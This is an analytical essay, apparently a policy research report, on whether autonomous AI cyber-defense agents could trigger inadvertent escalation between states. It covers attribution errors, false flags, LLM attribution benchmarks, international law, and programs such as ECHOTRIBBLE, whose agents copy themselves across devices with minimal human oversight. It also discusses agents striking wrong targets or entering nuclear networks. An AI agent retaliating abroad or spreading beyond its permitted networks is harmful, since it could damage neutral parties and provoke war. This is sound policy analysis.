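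This limit is real but could weaken. AI may shorten the preparation, as Lohn expects, and some responses need little. Flooding a website with traffic, for example, is fairly simple but can still worsen relations between rivals. A state may also already have spent years gaining access to a rival's power grid. If it let an agent use that access, a single response could do more harm than many minor ones. A shortage of prepared options therefore limits the number of exchanges more than it limits the damage.

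Humans would probably still decide whether to move from cyberattacks to armed force. Horowitz argues that leaders want to keep control over escalation and avoid limiting their own choices. He quotes the US government's 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre himself says that there are no real examples of accidental wars in history, and he doubts that incidents between autonomous systems would lead to full-scale war unless leaders were looking for an excuse. A flash war that stayed within cyberspace could still do serious damage, but it would be much less disastrous than an armed conflict.

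A human decision is a good safeguard only if the person has time and reliable information. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He had only minutes, but that was enough to check with the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction.

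*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes the absence of great-power war during the Cold War partly to leaders having hours to decide in a crisis, along with direct communication and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. A fast cyber exchange would not shorten the time a cabinet had to consider an air strike unless it damaged the systems that cabinet members needed to understand what was happening. If agents had disabled communications or early-warning computers, the cabinet might feel that it had to act before it knew who had started the exchange, which is a more plausible route to war than software starting one by itself.

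### How fast containment could prevent escalation

Faster responses can also make escalation less likely if they limit the damage. Suppose malware disables 20 computers a minute. An agent that isolates it after 30 seconds limits the loss to about 10 computers, while a human team that needs three hours loses 3,600. The attack is the same, but the victim's government has far more reason to retaliate in the second case. Early containment should also reduce public pressure on leaders, since support for harsh retaliation rises with the damage. If the attack does no visible harm, the public may never hear of it.

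Containment also gives officials time. Horowitz argues that faster detection of missiles could give leaders more time to think carefully. Similarly, once an agent has isolated the infected computers, the government no longer has to strike the attacker's server to stop the damage, and it can spend days or weeks investigating before it responds abroad.

Healey and Singh list other ways AI might reduce escalation. It could produce more secure software, find and fix weaknesses automatically, and take over work from overstretched human defenders. If networks became secure enough, minor attacks and weak attackers would no longer achieve much. They do not know whether these benefits will outweigh the help AI gives attackers.

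Fast containment also has risks. If a false alarm or an attacker's trick led an agent to shut down a hospital's systems, the victims might blame an attacker for damage that the defender's software caused. The ability to stop or undo the agent's actions would reduce this risk but not remove it, since losing a critical system for a few minutes can hurt someone.

Attackers would also adapt to faster defense. An intruder who now expects to remain in a network for months can wait and spy. If agents usually found and removed intruders within minutes, those who wanted to do damage would have to act immediately, perhaps with software that struck without further orders. This would add to the pressure Healey and Jervis describe to use access before losing it. In a crisis, when sabotage may matter more to an intruder than spying, faster defense could therefore encourage intruders to attack sooner, even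 if it prevents most of the damage.

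## Whether machines can tell who is attacking

After an agent contains an intrusion, officials can spend weeks finding out who was behind it. An agent that also struck back would have to identify the attacker itself, within the seconds or minutes it has to respond. Attribution is therefore a likely source of the mistakes in premise 2. Software can do parts of the work quickly, but it often names the wrong group in tests, and some of the evidence needed to correct it is not on the victim's network.

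### From a machine to a state

Investigators try to identify the machine an attack came from, the people operating it and the state responsible for them. In the earlier example of hackers who steal shipping schedules through a router in a dental clinic, the defender's logs would show the router's address, which correctly identifies the machine but not the people or the state. To find the server behind the router, investigators would need records from the clinic or its internet provider, or help from an intelligence agency that can already watch the traffic.

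Analysts try to identify the operators by looking for similarities with past intrusions. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual clues. Hackers may reuse web domains, security certificates, hosting companies or code. Variable names, debugging messages and grammar can point to the same programmers, and the order of an intruder's actions can reveal working habits. Security companies give each cluster of similar intrusions a name such as APT28 (APT is short for "advanced persistent threat"). Analysts may then know that the same people carried out several operations without knowing who they are or whom they work for.

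Linking the operators to a government often takes informants, intercepted messages or access to the hackers' own computers. Schneier on Security's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* quotes the scholar Ben Buchanan on one such operation. The US National Security Agency (NSA) broke into the networks of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR and found their source code, new tools and information about future targets. Agencies also exploit each other's access. According to *NSA Secretly Hijacked Existing Malware to Spy on N. Korea, Others*, the NSA secretly tapped into South Korea's spying on North Korean networks.

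| Level | Typical evidence | What software can speed up | What it cannot supply by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Addresses, server logs, hosting records | Tracing connections and matching addresses | Records held by foreign companies or police |
| Operator | Code, infrastructure, working habits | Comparing an intrusion with thousands of earlier ones | Data on groups that nobody has studied |
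| State | Informants, intercepted messages, access to hackers' computers | Searching and translating the material | Secret sources, and the political decision to accuse |

The level of attribution an agent needs depends on what it does. It can block an address without identifying who is behind it. To disable a foreign machine responsibly, it would also need to identify the machine's owner and what else runs on it. To retaliate against a government, it would need a reliable answer at all three levels.

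### How long governments have taken

Governments have taken anywhere from a few days to more than two years to blame another state publicly:

| Operation | Began or discovered | First formal US accusation | State blamed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic floods against Ukrainian banks and the defense ministry | February 15, 2022 | February 18, 2022 | Russia | 3 days |
| Sony Pictures hack | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014 | North Korea | 25 days |
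| Viasat satellite network attack | February 24, 2022 | May 10, 2022 | Russia | 75 days |
| WannaCry | May 12, 2017 | December 19, 2017 | North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | February 15, 2018 | Russia | Nearly 8 months |
| Olympic Destroyer | February 9, 2018 | October 19, 2020 | Russia | 32 months |

A government may identify an attacker long before it publicly names them, because it wants allies to join the accusation, has to protect a source or is preparing criminal charges. The delays in the table are therefore upper limits on how long the investigations took.

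In the two fastest cases, attribution was quick because the United States had been watching the suspects before they attacked. In 2022, US officials said they had seen known infrastructure of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, sending large amounts of traffic to Ukrainian addresses. In the Sony case, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010 and that its evidence helped convince President Obama that North Korea was responsible. Software could compare a new intrusion with such intelligence in seconds, but only if someone had already collected it.

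### Olympic Destroyer and false flags

On February 9, 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer hit the computers of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. It disabled the Wi-Fi, the official website and the ticketing system. Security researchers soon found that parts of the code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and other parts resembled tools Chinese hackers had used. Some of the methods resembled those of NotPetya, which was Russian malware.

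The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's tools contain a hidden record of the tools used, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in a Lazarus file. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus file. It did not fit the rest of the program, which its makers had built with a newer version of the tools.

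Other researchers traced the hackers' infrastructure instead of analyzing the code. Michael Matonis of the security company FireEye linked the documents the hackers used to trick their victims to a web domain from the 2016 attacks on US state election systems. Within weeks of the ceremony, US officials told the *Washington Post* that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. The Justice Department charged six GRU officers in October 2020.

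An agent that relied on matching code would probably have blamed North Korea within minutes. If South Korea had also allowed it to retaliate, the agent might have struck North Korean systems over an attack that North Korea had not carried out. The strike would have come during a diplomatic opening, on the night that athletes from both Koreas marched into the stadium together while Kim Jong Un's sister watched.

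False flags are more dangerous for a fast system than for a slow one, because a forger only has to fool it until it acts. Kaspersky exposed the forgery by checking whether two pieces of evidence were consistent. Software can run the same kind of check far faster than people can, if someone thinks to include it. But a forger can study a published detection method before choosing which clues to plant.

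In the tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5 was much better at matching an intrusion to a group than at spotting deliberate deception. It chose the right group in 89 percent of about 2,100 cases. In about 900 cases where it had to judge whether a clue was a false flag, meaning deliberately misleading, its F1 score was 0.68 out of 1. F1 combines the share of false flags a system catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

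AI could also make it easier for attackers to imitate other groups. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In the ten trials on a simulated company network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the imitated group's public profile, depending on the group. The researchers, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, conclude that this undermines attribution based on hackers' methods.

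That conclusion goes further than the experiment. No analysts or attribution software tried to identify the attackers, and the agents did not break in with custom malware or phishing emails, which can help identify an attacker. Attribution based on intercepted messages would be unaffected. But one result is a serious problem for fast attribution. Whichever group they imitated, the agents began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, and their behavior differed only later. A defensive agent that catches an intruder early will contain more of the damage but have less evidence of who the intruder is.

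Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI could eventually make confident attribution impossible, partly by spreading disinformation about who carried out an attack. They give no data on how likely this is. But AI could also help investigators find forgeries and process more intelligence.

### How accurate automated attribution is

Published results vary enormously with the test:

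| System | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifier, Williams and colleagues | Malware from 12 groups, all included in training | 91% |
| The same type of classifier | The same groups, with one left out of training | 78% on average, 54% at worst |
| GPT-4o in AURA, Rani and Shukla | 30 threat reports, naming the group | 63% |
| GPT-4o in AURA, Rani and Shukla | The same 30 reports, naming the country | 87% |
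| GPT-5.4, Berriche and colleagues | 50 questions from CTI-Bench | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, Berriche and colleagues | Attribution questions from AthenaBench | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Berriche and colleagues | 50 questions from CTI-Bench | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Berriche and colleagues | Attribution questions from AthenaBench | 42% |

The malware results come from Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*. Their basic classifier had to assign every sample to a group it knew, so it was always wrong about malware from other groups. The table gives precision, the share of the classifier's answers that were right, averaged across groups. The worst result came when the researchers left out the Gorgon Group, which analysts suspect is based in Pakistan. The classifier assigned many of its samples to APT28 or APT29, which analysts link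 to Russia, so an agent acting on those answers would have blamed the wrong country.

A language model can combine evidence from malware with other clues. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, gave several cooperating agents a library of 2,199 threat reports and tested them on 30 others. Some errors confused two groups from the same country, such as APT28 and APT29, which is why the system did better at naming countries. But a case counted as a success if any of the system's three attempts was right, whereas an agent about to retaliate would have to choose one of its three answers. With only 30 reports, the true success rate for countries could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent.

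Scores also depend on which questions researchers ask and how they grade the answers. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, applied the same grading method to two sets of attribution questions, and both leading models scored 40 percentage points lower on one set than on the other. On one question from CTI-Bench, a model blamed Transparent Tribe for the work of a related group, SideCopy. One of the test's official scoring rules marks this wrong, while another gives credit for a plausible answer. Across all 50 questions, that model scored 44 percent under the first rule and 70 percent under the second. A plausible but wrong answer may still help an analyst looking for leads, but it isn't good enough for a system choosing a target.

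Most of these tests also gave the language models material from reports in which analysts had already collected and described the evidence. An agent in the middle of an attack would have to work from raw logs and incomplete information. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 full-length reports and found the models inconsistent and overconfident. Those models are now old, and stronger ones have appeared even since Berriche and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2026. Better reasoning should reduce errors in comparing evidence, but it will help less when the evidence is missing or forged.

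### Why an accurate system can still accuse the wrong state

Even with much lower error rates, most of a system's accusations could be false if the state it looks for is rarely responsible for attacks. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose 1 percent of intrusions into a network come from state X. The system names X in 95 percent of those cases, and wrongly names X in 2 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 intrusions:

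- 100 come from X, and the system correctly names X in 95 of them.
- 9,900 come from someone else, and the system wrongly names X in 198 of them.

The system accuses X 293 times and is right 95 times, or about 32 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(X is responsible | the system names X) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.32

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of intrusions that come from X. If X were behind 30 percent of them, about 95 percent of the accusations would be right. At a base rate of 1 percent, the system could reach 95 percent only if it wrongly named X in about one in 2,000 of the intrusions carried out by others.

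A second check would also help. If it had the same error rates, and its errors were independent of the first system's, about 96 percent of the accusations that passed both would be right. A false flag can remove that independence, because a forger who plants North Korean code may also rent servers that North Korean hackers have used. Both checks would then wrongly blame North Korea. Forgers also have reason to imitate a state that the victim already suspects, so a high base rate can make a false accusation more believable.

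The same problem appears in real test data. Williams and colleagues built a classifier that gives no answer when the evidence is weak. In their hardest test, they trained it on 12 groups, and 87 percent of the test samples came from 60 other groups. It correctly named no group for 94 percent of the samples from those 60 groups. It gave an answer for 70 percent of the samples from the 12 groups, and about 95 percent of those answers were right.

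With 1,000 samples in those proportions, the classifier would correctly attribute about 86 samples from known groups and wrongly attribute about 52 from unknown ones. Only about 60 percent of all its answers would be right, even though the paper reports 92 percent precision for samples from known groups. Letting the classifier decline to answer is still much better than forcing it to guess. A defense agent that could decline would retaliate by mistake less often, but its reliability would depend on how many attackers it had never seen before.

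### The NSA's automated defenses and MonsterMind

The United States automated some responses to foreign hackers long before language models. The NSA's *TUTELAGE 411* (2015) is a set of slides from 2011 that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked and *Der Spiegel* published. The slides describe TUTELAGE, a system that helped protect Defense Department networks. The NSA placed the system where those networks meet the internet, so it could block traffic in either direction or redirect it, for example by sending an infected computer's messages to a safe server instead of the hackers' server.

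According to Buchanan, as quoted by Schneier on Security, the system could also slow an attack down, send unexpected replies, or let the hackers believe they had succeeded when nothing had reached the target. By 2011 it was blocking 28 major categories of threats, including Chinese operations. In one case, it stopped an attempt to hack four senior military leaders, among them the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

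TUTELAGE could respond quickly because NSA staff had already done the slow work of studying the hackers, sometimes from inside their networks, and had fed what they learned into the system. The software only had to recognize a known threat, which is much easier than working out who is behind a new one. A mistake would mainly have blocked or diverted legitimate traffic.

Buchanan also describes NSA programs that acted outside the defended network. The agency could pass intelligence it gathered to malicious code that it had already placed on computers around the world. Part of the NSA's system could then act on that intelligence by resetting a target's connections, redirecting internet traffic or delivering malicious code. These tools could do harm abroad, but he does not describe them as automatically counterattacking whoever had just attacked the United States.

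Snowden described such a system, MonsterMind, which Bamford (2014) revealed in *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World*, an August 2014 profile for *Wired*. According to the passages reproduced in Techdirt's *Snowden*, its software would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack from entering the country, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement."

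Snowden's account is the only public source for this retaliatory function, and it is unclear whether the program ever operated. *Wired* called it "in the works," while PBS News Hour said the government "ran" it. MonsterMind is therefore evidence that someone inside the NSA took the risk seriously, but not that the United States has let software retaliate.

Snowden's objection to the idea applies whether or not the program existed. The Dish's *This Snowden Profile Is Really About The NSA* (2014) quotes his warning that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." An attacker could disguise the source in two ways. In a simple flood of traffic, the sender can put a false return address on each message because it doesn't need a reply. An intruder who steals files needs replies but can relay them through hijacked computers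 in other countries. In both cases, software that retaliated against the apparent source would hit the wrong machine, even if it had detected the attack correctly.

### What the law requires before a countermeasure

International law treats a mistaken counterattack as the responsibility of the state that launched it. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal but becomes lawful because it responds to another state's illegal act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility:

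1. The other state must have broken an international obligation that it owed to the injured state. Many intrusions may not meet this condition, because governments disagree about whether spying by itself is illegal.
2. The act must be attributable to that state. It is if state officials carried it out, or if the hackers acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Sympathy with the hackers or a shared nationality is not enough.
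3. The countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state stop and repair the harm. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
4. The injured state must first call on the other to meet its obligations, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it has to act urgently to protect its rights.
5. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. It may not involve the use of force or violate fundamental human rights, and it must end when the other state complies.

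Some governments read the fourth condition loosely. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that the United Kingdom did not accept that it must always warn a state before responding to a covert cyber intrusion. A fast response is therefore not automatically illegal, but the responding state must still identify the attacker. According to the commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures based on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and it breaks the law itself if it targets the wrong state.

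The law sets no percentage of certainty. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state need not be absolutely certain but must act reasonably when it gathers information and draws conclusions. An automatic strike would be hard to defend as reasonable if it were based on a system whose accusations were right 32 percent of the time. A more accurate system could still fail the second condition, since code and server addresses rarely show who instructed the hackers.

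Countermeasures are also lawful only against the responsible state. They would not excuse breaking an obligation to the neutral country where the dental clinic is. A state could instead plead necessity, which does not require it to know who is responsible. But the plea works only if the state faces a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, has no other way to prevent it, and does not seriously harm an essential interest of another state. An attack about to cause a national blackout might qualify, but the theft of shipping schedules almost certainly would not.

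### Containing an attack without knowing its source

Most of these problems disappear if the agent acts only inside its own network. It can isolate an infected computer, reset a stolen password or restore a file without determining whether the intruder is a Russian officer or a teenager. In Pyeongchang, technicians had the Olympic systems running again by the next morning, long before anyone could prove who had attacked them. Attribution is necessary only when a response affects systems outside the network, so a military that confined its agents to its own systems could gain most of the speed advantage without relying on a machine to identify the attacker.

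The experiments by Balassone and colleagues support this view. Defense agents faced attackers imitating the same five groups on two simulated networks. The attackers succeeded in all ten trials on a company network and in none of the ten on a military one, where strong internal barriers kept them near the network's edge. The outcome did not depend on which group the attackers imitated.

Identifying the attacker can still help an agent defend its own network. If the agent recognizes a group's methods, it can look for the other tools that group usually leaves behind. When the agent is wrong, the defender loses time and may miss something, but systems in other countries aren't damaged. The mistake would still have outside effects if it led the agent to block a whole country's addresses.

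A false accusation can do harm even if the agent has no power to act on it. The agent's report may be the first thing officials read in a crisis, and naming a state with a high confidence score could influence their later decisions. In the tanker experiments, people wanted a milder response partly because they were unsure who was responsible. A confident but wrong report could remove that doubt and lead officials to order the retaliation that the agent was not allowed to carry out.

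## When defensive action abroad looks like an attack

An agent that correctly identifies its attacker can still cause a dispute if it acts inside that attacker's network. The people who find it there see an intruder and have to guess its purpose. Premise 3, that the affected state will notice an agent's action and read it as hostile, can therefore hold even when the agent has made no mistake. The risk is serious inside a rival's military networks, and greatest in those connected to its nuclear forces. Outside military networks, defensive software has disrupted computers around the world without causing disputes between governments.

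### The cybersecurity dilemma

Political scientists speak of a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel threatened. Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, applies the idea to hacking. His argument has four steps:

1. A state that wants the option of damaging a rival's network in a war has to break in long beforehand, study the network and adapt its tools. It may never intend to use them.
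2. States also break into foreign networks for defense, to learn which tools a rival's hackers use and whom they plan to attack.
3. Any intrusion into an important network is threatening, because the access needed for defensive spying is usually enough to delete data as well.
4. The state that finds the intruder cannot be sure of its purpose. It may respond to an attack that nobody had planned.

The NSA's operation against the Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR shows the second step. According to Buchanan, the agency first entered machines that the hackers used as relays, then five of the computers they used to launch operations. It found information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The operation gave the NSA early warning, but Chinese officers who discovered the intrusion could have taken it for an attempt to disable their own cyber forces.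 In an interview with Sebenius (2017), Buchanan wondered what they would have thought.

Technical evidence rarely settles whether an intruder is preparing an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* points out that a burst of communication between planted code and its owner may come before an attack, but also accompanies routine spying. An intruder in the controls of a power plant is more likely to be preparing sabotage than one in an email server, but may still only be spying. An intruder's purpose can also change. There is some evidence that the hackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout began by spying and decided on sabotage later.

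A simple calculation shows why "probably just spying" may not reassure a government. Let p be the probability that an intrusion is preparation for an attack, L the loss if the government ignores it and the attack comes, and C the loss from a response that would prevent the attack. Responding is worthwhile if p is greater than C/L. Suppose L is 100. If C is 1 for quietly removing the intruder, doing so makes sense even if the chance of an attack is only 2 percent. If C is 80 for a military strike that risks war, a strike makes sense only if an attack is more than 80 percent likely. These numbers are invented, but they fit the record, in which states have mostly responded to intrusions with measures much milder than force. In a crisis, p and L both rise, which strengthens the case for a strike.

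*Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) discusses several scholars' doubts that the dilemma leads to war. Jon Lindsay argues that leaders avoid cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seem provocative, and later because conventional weapons seem more effective. Rebecca Slayton disputes the common belief that attackers always have the advantage in cyberspace, a belief that makes the dilemma look worse than it is. Nina Kollars notes that a victim often cannot tell whether an intruder works for a state, and may hold back for that reason.

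Lindsay's objection is persuasive for decisions that leaders make themselves. It is less reassuring about an agent that already has permission to act abroad, because the agent does not wait for a leader to judge whether tensions are too high before it acts. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found conditions that could lead the United States and China into inadvertent escalation, but no case in which this had happened. It also acknowledges that a government might find an intrusion alarming and still decide that force was not worth using.

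### How US policy puts defense agents in this position

US Cyber Command pursues persistent engagement partly because it is supposed to bring stability. This approach sends US operators into foreign networks for defensive reasons. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy called this "defending forward," or disrupting hostile activity at its source. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found that official US policy recognized the danger that a rival could mistake espionage for preparation for an attack, but that the new strategy might increase that danger. In 2020, China and the United States had no crisis hotline specifically for cyber incidents.

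Using agents for this work would make the problem worse in one respect. An agent can strike within seconds only if it already has access to the rival's network, so the military would have to break in during peacetime and leave that access, or the agent itself, in place. To the rival, this would look like the groundwork for an attack in Buchanan's first step.

Cyber Command also sends teams, at the invitation of partner countries, to search those countries' networks for hackers. The host has consented and knows who is there and why, so it has no reason to fear the teams. The state whose hackers they catch may be annoyed, but the teams have not entered its networks.

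In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US government promises to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption." The strategy does not show that the military has sent any defense agent abroad, but it lists the two tasks together. A Chinese analyst who has read it and finds an American agent in a Chinese network has no reason to assume that the agent is there for defense.

The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE program gives that analyst more reason to be suspicious. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports that a document for potential contractors describes the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The agents would move through computer networks on their own to find and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

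Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found other public details in records from the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the program with Army Cyber Command's technology center. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight," including on networks not connected to the internet. In one example from the organizers' slides, the tool starts on a single laptop, searches the local network and creates versions of itself that can run on an iPad, a Mac and a Windows PC. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and the Army's team chose one on October 8, 2026. The slides listed a prototype for about November 23, but there was still no contract in October, so the date may have slipped.

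ECHOTRIBBLE is therefore weak evidence of how defense agents will behave, though good evidence of what a rival might fear when it finds one. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes the Army's defensive program, Project Griffin, whose agents would take in data from the Army's own sensors and automatically act against intruders. If these agents stay on Army networks, a rival is unlikely to meet them unless its hackers break into those networks. If the Army sent them abroad, the rival would have trouble telling them from ECHOTRIBBLE's.

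### Cyber activity near nuclear weapons

Misreading an agent would be most dangerous near nuclear weapons or the systems that leaders use to detect an attack, communicate and give orders. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) examines how a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude, during a crisis or a conventional war, that an enemy was trying to disable its nuclear forces. The state might then threaten to use its weapons, move them out of their bases or, at worst, fire some before it lost them. Acton thinks China and Russia are the most likely to fear such an attack. The United States worries less about losing its weapons, but its 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its command and warning systems.

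One risk is that a state mistakes spying for an attack. Nuclear powers have good defensive reasons to watch each other's forces, such as spotting preparations for a launch. But a target that discovers the spying learns that some of its defenses have failed. Acton compares such spying to flying armed drones over a rival's nuclear forces, which a state with purely defensive aims would have obvious reasons not to do. An agent that can disable software as well as observe it resembles the armed drone. It is also harder to assess than ordinary malware, because what it does next may depend on what it finds or on new instructions. Agents would therefore make this mistake more likely, unless they had no means of doing damage and the target could establish that quickly.

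Malware can also spread by accident from ordinary military networks to nuclear ones. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles, aircraft or other delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so the networks that support them may be connected. Some US communication and early-warning systems serve both kinds of operation. An agent that copies itself from device to device, as in the ECHOTRIBBLE slides, increases this risk. Unlike a simple worm, it could in principle check where it is before moving on. But the check could easily fail, because a computer that relays messages for a missile unit may carry no sign that some of the missiles are nuclear.

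In Acton's third mechanism, a state blames its adversary for an intrusion by someone else. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, US officials discovered that hackers had broken into military networks and assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. Software that attributes intrusions with too much certainty could encourage the same error. Agents would also increase the number of intruders. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter US nuclear networks, and if each can send more agents at little cost, the United States is more likely to find one during a crisis with a different country.

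A false alarm can occur when no one has hacked anything. If an aging component fails during a crisis, the operators may suspect a cyberattack, especially if they would otherwise get the blame. This is the one mechanism that an agent could trigger without acting abroad. Suppose that during a crisis, a defense agent protecting a nuclear command network mistakes harmless traffic for an intrusion and cuts off a communications computer. Officers would lose a link to their forces without knowing why. The agent's log would record the cause, but this would prevent a false alarm only if someone read the log before the officers drew a conclusion.

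### Putting nuclear systems off limits

The obvious remedy is to forbid agents, and perhaps all hackers, from entering nuclear systems. States have a strong interest in such a rule because avoiding a nuclear war is worth much more than the intelligence they would give up. Acton suggests that two or more states could agree not to conduct cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. Inspectors could not verify the agreement as they verify limits on missiles, but each state would be scanning its own networks, so a violator would risk discovery and an intrusion in return.

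Some evidence suggests that such promises can work. Acton cites the 2015 agreement in which China and the United States renounced commercial cyber theft. Three years later, a US counterintelligence agency judged that Chinese activity was lower than before the agreement and aimed mostly at defense contractors and technology companies. Political pressure helped produce that result, and spying on nuclear forces is worth more to a military than stealing trade secrets. But the incentive to comply with a promise covering nuclear forces would also be stronger.

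The harder problem is defining what is off limits. A ban that left out systems with both nuclear and conventional roles would miss some of the most dangerous cases, but one that included them would put many ordinary military targets out of reach. Agents add a practical difficulty because they would need to recognize a forbidden network to obey the ban, and no government wants to give its rival a list of the computers that control its nuclear weapons. A military could do without such a list by allowing its agents to enter only specific networks that people had already studied. That would reduce the risk of an agent entering a nuclear system by mistake, although the studies could still be wrong.

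An agreement could also cover what happens after an accident. In *Accidents and Escalation in a Cyber Age*, Szarejko and Arquilla (2021) propose a channel for reporting cyber accidents, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the US and Soviet navies signaled their movements to each other and reported accidents through naval attachés. The cyber channel would be less reliable, as they acknowledge. When two ships collide, both captains know who was involved, but a state that reported a cyber accident would have to admit to an operation that the victim might never have traced. The victim also might not believe that the damage was unintended.

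### Defensive software that reached other people's computers

Defensive software has affected computers outside its makers' networks several times. None of these cases involved an AI agent or a crisis between rivals, but they show how governments have reacted when programs meant to improve security acted without permission or malfunctioned.

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. An unknown programmer released another worm, Welchia, that entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and then searched for more machines. This search created enough traffic to slow networks around the world. Welchia disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems. In September, it disabled the State Department's visa-screening system for several hours.

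On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for software that watches for intrusions. Windows computers that installed it crashed, and many could not restart without help. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Within about six hours of the release, CrowdStrike's chief executive said publicly that the cause was a defect, not a cyberattack.

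The removal of PlugX was more deliberate. US officials say hackers working for the Chinese government used a version of this malware that spread through USB drives. The hackers later abandoned a server that controlled it, and in 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the server's address for $7. Infected computers in more than 170 countries were still contacting that address. Sekoia could have tried to clean all of them with the malware's built-in command to delete itself, but it offered to let each country decide whether to clean the machines on its territory.

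French police began removing the PlugX malware with Sekoia's help in July 2024, and other European countries took part. The FBI used the same server as the French police to delete PlugX from 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It first tested the delete command to make sure it would not harm the machines and obtained a series of court warrants. It also notified the owners through their internet providers.

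| Case | Permission | Known author? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | None | No | Only a short note in the code |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Customers had installed the software | Yes | Within hours |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | From national authorities, and in the US from a court | Yes | Public announcements and notices to owners |

The CrowdStrike case is the best evidence that a quick explanation helps. The outage did more visible damage than most state cyberattacks, but its victims knew whose software had failed, had chosen to run it and could complain to the company. A military would find this harder to copy because, even if it admitted that its agent had caused an outage, the foreign victims would never have agreed to let the agent in.

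Permission mattered most in the PlugX operations. Most owners had not agreed to the deletion in advance, but a government with authority over their territory had. China and Iran were among the countries with the most infected machines, so an American or French agent ordered to clean every computer that contacted the server would have changed files inside both. Even if it had only deleted malware, Iranian officials might reasonably have asked what else it had done. Permission also matters for the hijacked router in the dental clinic. If the neutral country's police delete the malware, or let an ally do it, there is little to dispute.

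Welchia caused no dispute between states, even though it spread without permission, had no known author, came with hardly any explanation and interfered with a military network. This was probably because nobody suspected a state. The worm struck indiscriminately, appeared to be an individual's work and did damage that administrators could repair. Consent and a quick explanation therefore help prevent disputes but are not always necessary. They matter most when the victim already suspects a particular government, as it would if a similar program came from a rival's military during a standoff.

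### Blocking, rerouting and deception

Defense agents could affect other countries without entering a foreign computer. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that an agent's sensible local decision to block traffic, reroute it or deceive an intruder may have effects across a border before anyone has warned the countries affected. The argument is sound, but the severity of the effects depends on which measure the agent takes.

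Blocking is usually the least serious defensive action. If an agent blocks a foreign cloud company, the company's computers still work, and the defender can lift the block in moments. A block can have much larger effects when it involves equipment that other networks rely on. In February 2008, the Pakistani government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. To comply, Pakistan Telecom announced a false route to the site within Pakistan, but the announcement leaked to networks abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. That was censorship rather than defense, and network engineers at other companies fixed it without a diplomatic crisis. A defense agent that controls a national provider's routes could make the same mistake.

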